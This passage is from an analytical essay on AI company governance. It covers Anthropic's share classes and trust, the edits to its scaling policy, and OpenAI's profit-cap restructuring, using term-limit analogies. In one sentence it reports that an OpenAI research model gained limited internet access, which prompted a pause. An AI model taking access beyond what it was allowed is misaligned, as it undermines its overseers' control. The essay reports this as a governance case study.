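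| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
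| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of every director the trustees don't choose. Even if every holder of a Class A share voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 to 49.9. Selling more Class A shares doesn't change this, because the single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders also own Class A shares, so they actually control more than 50.1 percent.

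The co-founders' share of the company's value is much lower. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. By those figures, the company has about 17 billion shares, and the seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth of them. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. They would still keep their votes, because a co-founder can give away 98 percent and still have a say over the Class F share.

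Founder control of this general kind is fairly common. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in combining a founders' majority with trustees who elect most of the board.

The founders can use their 50.1 percent only if a majority of them agree on a vote. Otherwise, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders, which in effect lets ordinary shareholders decide. The group has seven members, so four make a majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, would therefore need two of the other five to vote with them.

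The group can also shrink from seven to three without losing its power, because the Class F share expires once fewer than three have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. A majority of three is two, so two people who had given away nearly all their stock could control the general vote of one of the world's most valuable companies.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves Mann out of the voting group, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a cofounder. Because membership depends on how the group is defined, checking who controls a "founders' vote" requires the list of names.

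*Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, via KSL) reports that after the Class F share expires, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. This arrangement, called a staggered board, slows down anyone who buys a large stake to replace the directors, because only about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

### One vote short

The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which lets them choose three of the board's seven directors. The trustees choose the other four, so the founders can't elect the whole board, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

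The trustees' directors outnumber those elected by the founders by only four to three. If the founders' three vote together, they need only one of the trustees' four to win. If one of the trustees' board seats is empty, the split is three to three, and under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties.

The trustees also lack full control over one of the four seats, which Zinner notes requires an additional approval. How much this matters depends on who gives the approval. If the founders or the directors they elect can refuse it, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

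Trustees can remove a director they elected, so one who repeatedly sides with management might lose the seat. But removal comes too late to undo some decisions, such as the release of a model. The trustees can't make those decisions themselves, because Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains. They act mainly by choosing and advising directors. The Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions, which is best understood as a power the trustees exercise through their directors. In the earlier charter, loops found a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumed that its purpose was to give those directors time to object.

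The trustees' majority still has value, because directors chosen by people with no stock are freer to vote against a profitable plan than directors whom investors could remove. But the structure gives the trustees only a chance to stop the founders, provided that all of their directors agree, rather than control of the company.

### Who can overrule the trustees now

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes long analyses of AI companies' documents, reviewed the full filing two days after Anthropic published it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

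The employees' role is probably to give or withhold consent when somebody wants to change the trust or another protected part of the structure. Their shares carry no financial rights, and Anthropic says they carry votes only on "certain limited matters", which would be an odd description of shares meant for ordinary elections. Popular AI describes those matters as "specified protections".

Mowshowitz's conclusion is consistent with the LessWrong post because the two concern different documents. In early October the charter contained no override, and the post's author expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the listing. Anthropic then made that amendment, which added the founders' share and authorized the employees' class.

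The share of votes needed for an override matters as much as who casts them. Requiring approval from nine-tenths of employees is a serious obstacle to an override, while requiring a bare majority of those who vote may not be. It also matters whether the override can abolish the trust or only alter its powers. A director or investor relying on the trust should look for both answers in the prospectus, under "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock", and then compare them with the trust agreement.

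On Mowshowitz's reading, the smallest group that could overrule the trustees is four founders and however many employees the rules require, so everyone in it works for Anthropic or helped start it. In the first combination under the older charter, the founders also needed outside investors' votes.

It is hard to predict whether employees would go along with an attack on the trust. Many joined a company that advertises its concern about safety, and some would resist, much as Chiluba's own legislators resisted him. But their salaries depend on the company's leaders, and those with stock would gain if a change raised the share price. A Nigerian senator could vote against the president and keep the seat at least until the next election, but an employee may feel less secure, particularly if managers can find out how individuals voted.

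### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic has a good argument for protecting itself from outside shareholders. The Class F share blocks the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales blame for amoral drift, because someone who bought every Class A share would hold only 49.9 percent of the vote. The staggered board offers some protection later. Reuters connects the design to Anthropic's long-standing worry that AI could end up in authoritarian or nefarious hands.

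Amazon and Google illustrate the protection, since together they own 28 percent of the company and have no general vote. Zinner gives their holdings after the offering as 14.6 and 13.4 percent, before counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power and have contracts with it, and suppliers can use contract terms to pressure a customer even without votes. Zinner cautions that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them that way.

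The restrictions also didn't prevent Anthropic from raising money. The offering and a private sale alongside it brought in nearly $120 billion before fees, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic had told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. One sale at a time of enormous interest in AI is limited evidence, but it counts against the claim that investors will never pay for shares with so little power.

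The case for giving the protected votes to the founders is weaker. Anthropic described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, and their pledges to give away most of their stock reduce the financial reason to doubt it. But presidents seeking another term have often made similar claims about themselves, and a constraint exists partly because nobody can verify such claims in advance.

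Anthropic also said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This covers the possibility that the Class T stock might disappear or end up with somebody who isn't bound by the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but those provisions are a much weaker safeguard than the trust because outsiders would find a breach hard to detect.

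Critics reply that the structure protects Anthropic from investors by placing heavy trust in a few insiders. Popular AI accepts that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it gives a small group authority over safety and access decisions that may shape Claude for years. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run the company once enough founders have left, and thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If that description is right, the trustees might protect the company from scandal and still approve a dangerous model.

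The critics have the stronger argument on one point. Anthropic's reasons explain why outside investors should not be able to abolish the trust, but not why founders and employees should be able to do it together. Somebody has to operate the failsafe, but it could be somebody who doesn't run the company or work for it.

### The five questions applied to the new shares

The founders gain most from the change. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and investors with preferred stock elected one. The founders' share now decides all three elections. The trustees kept the right to four seats, so the founders' gain came from investors and, at least on the board, not from the trust. The founders could have left themselves out, for instance by giving the 50.1 percent to people with no role in management.

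Zinner dates the trustees' right to elect four directors to February 2026, and the founders received their share in November. There is an innocent explanation for this timing, though it looks bad at first. A company has to decide who will control it before it sells stock to the public. The old amendment thresholds also relied on classes of preferred stock, which normally convert into ordinary shares when a company goes public, so Anthropic would have needed new thresholds anyway. Anyone who ties a threshold to a class of stock should specify what threshold applies once that class no longer exists.

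The hardest question here is whether there was independent consent. On October 7, directors chosen by the trustees held only three of the six occupied seats, so a board vote then would not have proved that an independent majority agreed. The investors who bought shares in November accepted the structure, but the trust exists to protect the public from decisions that may suit investors. The best evidence would be a recorded vote by the trustees themselves on both the founders' share and the employees' power to help overrule the trust.

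Outside investors are more restricted than before, because they can't win a general vote even if they all agree. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders are less restricted, because they no longer need investors' votes to overrule the trustees and can seek their own staff's votes instead.

Anthropic gave notice and explained its reasons in a public filing 25 days before November 20. That was enough time for investors to decide whether to buy, but rather little for anyone who hoped to persuade the company to change the design.

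Creating the new shares did not evade the trust, since the trustees kept every seat they were entitled to and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the new structure does make it possible to evade the trust later. Outside shareholders would now struggle to remove it, while founders who had fallen out with the trustees could try to do so whenever they chose, by winning over the employees.

A drafter copying the design can block most of that route and still keep the failsafe. The second vote could go to people who neither work for the company nor own its shares. If employees keep that vote, they should cast it by secret ballot, and any reduction in the trustees' powers could be delayed by at least a year so that the founders could not use the reduction to win the dispute that prompted it.

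## Checking what the company can rewrite alone: scaling policies

In a 1993 referendum, New York City's voters limited their mayor and council members to two consecutive terms, and in 1996 they rejected a proposal to allow three. The limit was part of the city charter, but the council could change the limit by passing an ordinary local law. In October 2008 Mayor Michael Bloomberg, whose second term was due to end the next year, asked the council to do so. Five members introduced the bill, New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the New York city charter* (2008), "by request of the Mayor". Sixteen days later the council passed it 29 to 22.

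The bill allowed 34 of the 51 council members to run again, as well as the mayor, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Statement on Proposals to Change New York City's Term Limits Law*. Before the final vote, members voted 28 to 22 against an amendment calling for a referendum, as amNY's *Term Limits Vote* (2008) reports. In a Quinnipiac poll that week, 89 percent of New Yorkers had wanted one. The council justified the extension by saying that the city needed continuity in its leadership during a financial crisis, according to JURIST's *New York council amends charter to extend term limits for Bloomberg* (2008).

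Bloomberg won a third term in 2009. A year later voters restored the two-term limit, and this time barred the council from changing it for officials already in office.

Two referendums had shown public support for the original limit but had not legally protected it from the people it limited. So the next check is whether the constrained party can change a rule by its own ordinary decision. Scaling policies are the most exposed to such changes of the five constraints on AI developers, because the company's board or executives can rewrite them.

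### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its protections were too weak for its models, until it had strengthened them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so (Anthropic 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

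Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic also would not accept catastrophic risk from its own models just because other companies' models posed it, a rule meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

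The procedure for changing the policy has stayed much the same since 2023. The board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since 2024, the policy has specified that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, propose changes. The trustees can object to a change, but the procedure doesn't give them a veto.

These are the most important changes made under that procedure:

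| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Substantial loosening only in "a situation of extreme emergency" | "We might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones and poses a serious risk | Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small |
| October 2024 | Test for new dangers at least every three months | Every six months | The shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones |
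| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" | Theft by the few employees capable of it adds little to the risk |
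| February 2026 | "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" when safeguards fall behind | Industry-wide safety recommendations that "we cannot commit to following" alone | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |

The October 2024 clause on rivals began to undo the unconditional promise, although few readers would have noticed it. Anthropic put it in a footnote to the rule on policy changes, and the company's changelog doesn't include it among the eleven notable changes from that month. The clause, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), let the company lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, where it had previously needed an emergency or a rogue state. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

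The new testing interval came after a small breach of the old one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra days had made them better. That may well be true, and three days is trivial. But after missing the deadline, the company doubled the time allowed, which a company can always do when it writes its own rules.

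### Eight days before the stricter level

Anthropic's May 2025 edit narrowed what the security standard for its third safety level had to achieve. The company published the edit on May 14 and activated that level for the first time on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Its effect depends on how the policy defines a "sophisticated" insider. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes anyone who has standing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or who can request temporary access. The exception used to cover unusually skilled spies working for a state, and now it also covers these insiders, who are the people best placed to steal the weights.

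Anthropic had a reasonable argument for this. The third level exists mainly to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons, and a trick that defeats a model's refusals for every user is more likely to give them that help than a theft by an employee. But if the argument was sound in May, it was probably sound months earlier, when nobody could have suspected the company of weakening a requirement just before it applied. The invented developer Harrow changed its rule nine days before the rule would bind, and Anthropic made its edit eight days before it had to meet the requirement. Anthropic's change was much narrower, and the company disclosed it in advance and gave reasons, but nobody independent had to approve it, and no other protection against those insiders replaced it.

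The 2023 policy required Anthropic to define the fourth level's tests before it trained any model at the third. The March edit also removed this duty shortly before it mattered. The duty that replaced it, to reconsider the thresholds when safeguards went up, is easier to meet because the company doesn't need to have the next set of tests ready.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third full version, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger protections are mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone if it cannot provide them.

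Anthropic would still delay in two situations. First, it would delay if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead in developing a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. That delay would last until it could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Second, it would delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor that had or would soon have such a model could make that case. That delay would last until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

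Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of these conditions holds. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, neither duty to delay takes effect. A drafter who wanted to make a conditional promise harder to escape would reverse the burden of proof and keep the duty in force until somebody showed that a rival's conduct had made it pointless.

The rewrite also added checks. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trustees must approve the report. The trustees can therefore veto a report that relies on this argument, though they have no such veto over the policy's text. But Anthropic does not publish a new Risk Report with every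 model, so a model may be on sale before the trustees vote on the report that covers it.

Some later edits tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it cut the number of employees who must see the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a promise that is very hard to break because it only requires the company to consider a pause.

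When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, the old version was getting more demanding, but nothing public shows that it was about to stop the company. In its favor, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". But two weeks earlier it had reported increasing difficulty in ruling out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would not automatically have required a pause. It would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a risk report on that subject anyway.

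Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite on the day it appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The first claim is correct, and the second is accurate from October 2024 onward, but it overstates the warning in the 2023 text, which mentioned only an extreme emergency and expressly rejected other companies' models as an excuse. Someone who joined or invested in Anthropic in early 2024 had good reason to think the promise was firmer than it turned out to be.

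Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless, and asks why others should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Anthropic did not violate the policy, since it followed its own procedure and announced the change openly. But the pause was the policy's central commitment, and the procedure let the board remove it without any independent party's agreement. The trustees had chosen some of the directors by then, but had only a right to be consulted.

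### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI calls its scaling policy the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

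OpenAI's conditions were that before making an adjustment, it would confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also tell the public and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition improves on Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which set no minimum, but a minimum just above the least careful competitor's safeguards may be very low.

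As at Anthropic, insiders decide on changes. An internal safety group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model would need a review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. Teams must also prepare safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough. The announcement followed an eleven-day pause in training and testing OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company that can rewrite its policy alone can therefore strengthen it as well as weaken it, and may strengthen it after a scare. But the same people could drop the reviews later, when the scare is forgotten and a launch is late.

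Google DeepMind had less to retract because its February 2025 framework already stated that adopting the measures it described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Disclosing this condition from the start is more candid than making an absolute promise with an exception in a footnote, though a conditional plan gives the public less to rely on.

### Should a promise to pause depend on rivals?

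All three developers now make some version of the same argument, and Anthropic explains it most fully. It argues that the danger to society depends on all advanced AI systems together, not on one company's share. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer also loses revenue, and with it the ability to study the most advanced models and influence regulation. An unconditional promise to stop would then oblige it to make the world less safe.

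Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive put it more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

This argument is better than the usual excuse of a president who wants another term, because the president's successor would be bound by the same constitution, while a developer that stops may lose its lead to a rival with no constraints. A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation that an absolute one cannot. Rivals have a reason to take precautions if Anthropic will match them only when they do, whereas if Anthropic will stop regardless, they can gain an advantage without taking any.

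The main reply is that the promise was supposed to withstand competition. A company is most tempted to rush out a dangerous model when a competitor is about to launch, so a promise that lapses at that point doesn't bind the company in the case it was made for. Anthropic understood this in 2023, which is why its policy ruled out pointing to other companies' models as a justification.

Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose four developers each rate their safeguards at 10 on an agreed scale, and each may weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, as long as its own stay above that rival's. A newcomer releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. One of the four drops to 6, and the others, now at a disadvantage, follow. Each can truthfully claim to be safer than the newcomer and to have added only a little to the danger. Yet four of the five systems are now much less safe,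 and only part of the harm comes from the newcomer's customers. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each developer would apply it to its own decision, and each addition looks small on its own.

The argument also depends on whether a rival's safeguards are worse, whether that rival is close behind, and whether a pause would lose the lead. The company making the argument is badly placed to judge these questions, because it knows little about its rivals' unreleased models and earns money by answering yes. New York's council faced a real financial crisis in 2008, but most of the members who decided that the crisis required experienced leaders would get to run again as a result.

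On balance, the competition argument justifies writing an exception into a promise, but not letting the company invoke it alone. Anthropic's first policy came close to a workable design because its emergency exception required consultation with governments. A drafter could keep an exception for reckless rivals but require the trustees, or an outside laboratory with access to both companies' test results, to confirm the facts before the company could use it.

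### A delay that no rule required

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause alone, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had chosen alone to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes another step, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones.

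This is serious evidence that a developer will sometimes give up time without being forced to. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and for one company's schedule it probably is. The effect on the wider danger may be much smaller, because rivals keep working and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

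The delay also weakens the competition argument, at least for short pauses. In February Anthropic feared that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead, but by November it evidently judged a six-week delay acceptable. Its leaders could reply that they had objected to promising a pause in advance, not to pausing itself. That position is consistent, and an April edit to the policy had made clear that the company remained free to stop whenever it saw fit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks.

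The delay, though, is like the retirement of a president who faces no term limit. It is some evidence about the person in office, but not about whether a rule would bind a successor, or the same person in a harder year. Amodei chose the length of the delay and can choose when it ends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this objection to an earlier essay of Amodei's, asking whether the industry should police itself at all when the company calling for restraint is also winning the race.

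Voluntary restraint can still become a firmer constraint, as George Washington's did. Amodei hopes for a similar effect, a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice helps it recruit and pushes rivals to copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build the most powerful systems, which encourages others to do the same, and that its best practice is still far from good enough. Six weeks is too little time to tell whether a custom is forming. It would be better evidence if a rival delayed its own model, or if Anthropic delayed one again when it was behind.

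### When the law requires a policy

Governments have begun to attach legal duties to scaling policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Oxford research institute GovAI, describes AI companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to Ortutay.

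The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

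Under these duties, a developer that quietly ignored its own framework would break California law. It also could not leave an important change out of its public explanation, the way Anthropic's changelog omitted the clause on rivals in 2024.

But both sets of rules are better at catching a company that departs from its framework than at stopping it from weakening the framework. Had SB 53 applied in 2024, Anthropic might have violated it by finishing its tests three days after the deadline, but it could have doubled the deadline to six months just by publishing a new text and a reason. Likewise, Harrow would risk a penalty if it released its main model without the promised 90-day wait, but not if it first deleted the wait and posted a justification within the month. A company that wants to do something its framework forbids therefore has a strong reason to change the framework first.

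The European rules leave less room for this. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least in line with the state of the art, and the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their policies contain. A regulator could therefore object that a change, even if properly explained, left the public with too little protection. But the regulator would have to establish what the state of the art is, and that standard may have fallen if every leading developer has loosened its policy for the same competitive reasons.

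Readers can also easily check the wrong document. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement, so a promise in the policy may have no counterpart in the framework the law protects. Anyone relying on a particular promise should look for it in the published compliance framework and check whether the wording there is equally strong.

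To prevent weakening, a law would have to set a minimum that the company cannot edit. Amodei has proposed something like this, including government power to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Until such a law exists, a developer could copy the change New York's voters made in 2010, when they stopped the council from changing the term limit for anyone in office. A scaling policy could require the trustees' consent to any loosening and apply it only to models whose training has not yet begun. The board could still correct a bad rule, but it could not loosen the rule for a model it was about to sell.

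## Checking whether the whole structure can be replaced: OpenAI's profit cap and restructuring

Peru's 1979 constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row. Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, replaced the whole constitution instead of amending that rule, and was still in office ten years later.

Fujimori closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support. A new assembly controlled by his allies wrote another constitution, which voters narrowly approved in October 1993. It allowed one immediate re-election, so the second term he won in 1995 should have been his last. But in 1996 Congress passed a law giving an "authentic interpretation" of the constitution. According to Versteeg and colleagues, this law meant that his term from 1990 to 1995 did not count toward the limit.

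Peru's Constitutional Tribunal had seven judges and needed six votes to strike down a law. In January 1997 three of them held that the 1996 law could not apply to Fujimori, and in May Congress dismissed all three. Fujimori won a third term in 2000 after his opponent withdrew from the runoff, then fled to Japan that November amid a corruption scandal. In 2001, too late to affect the election, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru had violated the judges' rights.

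Côte d'Ivoire's president, Alassane Ouattara, got around a two-term limit with less force. The limit was in place when he took office, and a new constitution kept it in 2016. In March 2020, near the end of his second term, he said he would step down. His party's candidate died in July, and in August Ouattara announced that he would run after all, arguing that the 2016 constitution had reset his term count. The Constitutional Council allowed him to run.

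In both countries, a sentence stating that earlier terms counted would have removed the argument. It is best to write that sentence before anyone has a reason to oppose it. Gambia's 2020 draft constitution would have counted the sitting president's current term, and his supporters in the legislature blocked it.

Making a constitution hard to amend offers little protection against replacement, since countries replace such constitutions more often, according to research that Versteeg and colleagues cite. Ecuador's Rafael Correa lacked the votes in Congress to amend the constitution, which had no procedure for its own replacement. In 2007 he instead held a referendum on calling a constituent assembly, and more than 80 percent of voters said yes. The next year, a smaller majority approved the constitution that the assembly wrote.

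Companies can replace their founding documents more easily than countries can, by merging, converting to another legal form, or moving the business into a new entity. In 1998 Avatex, a Delaware company, planned to merge into an empty subsidiary created for the purpose. Some of its shareholders had the right to vote on harmful changes to its charter, but the merger would eliminate the charter altogether. The Delaware Supreme Court let them vote on the merger because their clause covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Shareholders of Warner Communications, whose clause lacked those words, had lost a similar case in 1989.

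OpenAI's profit cap did not survive the company's restructuring, so anyone relying on a constraint should find out which document or entity it depends on and whether it would survive if someone replaced that document or entity.

### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of first-round investors at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. If that investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

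The 100x cap applied only to the first round of investment. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. By 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published in November 2023, reported that a rule change would raise the profit cap by 20 percent a year starting in 2025. The forum post cites The Information for the same change and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The two news reports are decent evidence of the change, but outsiders can't confirm which caps it covered without the investors' agreements.

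If the 20% annual increases compound, the cap doubles in about 3.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2).

| Years of 20% increases | Cap, as a multiple of the investment | Most that $10 million can return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 3.8 | 200 | $2 billion |
| 5 | 249 | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $6.2 billion |
| 15 | 1,541 | $15.4 billion |

An investment can reach a cap like this only by growing faster than 20 percent a year. If a stake is already worth 50 times its original value and grows at 25 percent a year, it would reach a fixed cap of 100 times in about three years, but it would need about 17 years to reach a cap that starts at 100 times and rises 20 percent a year. A drafter could use a clause like this to make the cap almost irrelevant while leaving the words "capped profit" in every public description of the company.

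### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

By October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reports that investors in that autumn's funding round made their money conditional on the company adopting a new structure within two years. A later round, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, required the change by the end of 2025.

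OpenAI announced its restructuring plan on December 27, 2024. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, this would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The nonprofit's stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion.

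The attorneys general of Delaware and California could obstruct the restructuring because they had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary was all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, and her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation that lasted a year and a half.

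In April 2025, researchers, academics and former employees published an open letter urging the two attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes the company crediting discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general.

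OpenAI kept its position on the cap. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati called the May announcement a smart business choice because it let OpenAI avoid a long fight with Delaware, and the company still expected to satisfy its investors by giving them ordinary stock. Altman told reporters the new structure would be easier to understand and help the company raise capital (Fortune, 2025).

Altman also gave a reason of principle in the letter *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025). He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. A cap at one company does matter less if many companies share the profits, but in that case OpenAI's investors would seldom reach their caps, so keeping them would cost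 little. The caps would cost investors a great deal only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, the situation OpenAI had designed them for. The better argument for removing the caps is the practical one that investors pay for the chance of an enormous gain, and a company that rules it out will raise less money or raise it on worse terms.

The recapitalization, which exchanged the old profit-sharing units for shares, closed on October 28, 2025. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for 20 concessions.

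### What ended and what the nonprofit kept

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% (reported in 2023), plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion (reported) | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints all directors and can veto safety decisions |
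| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit |

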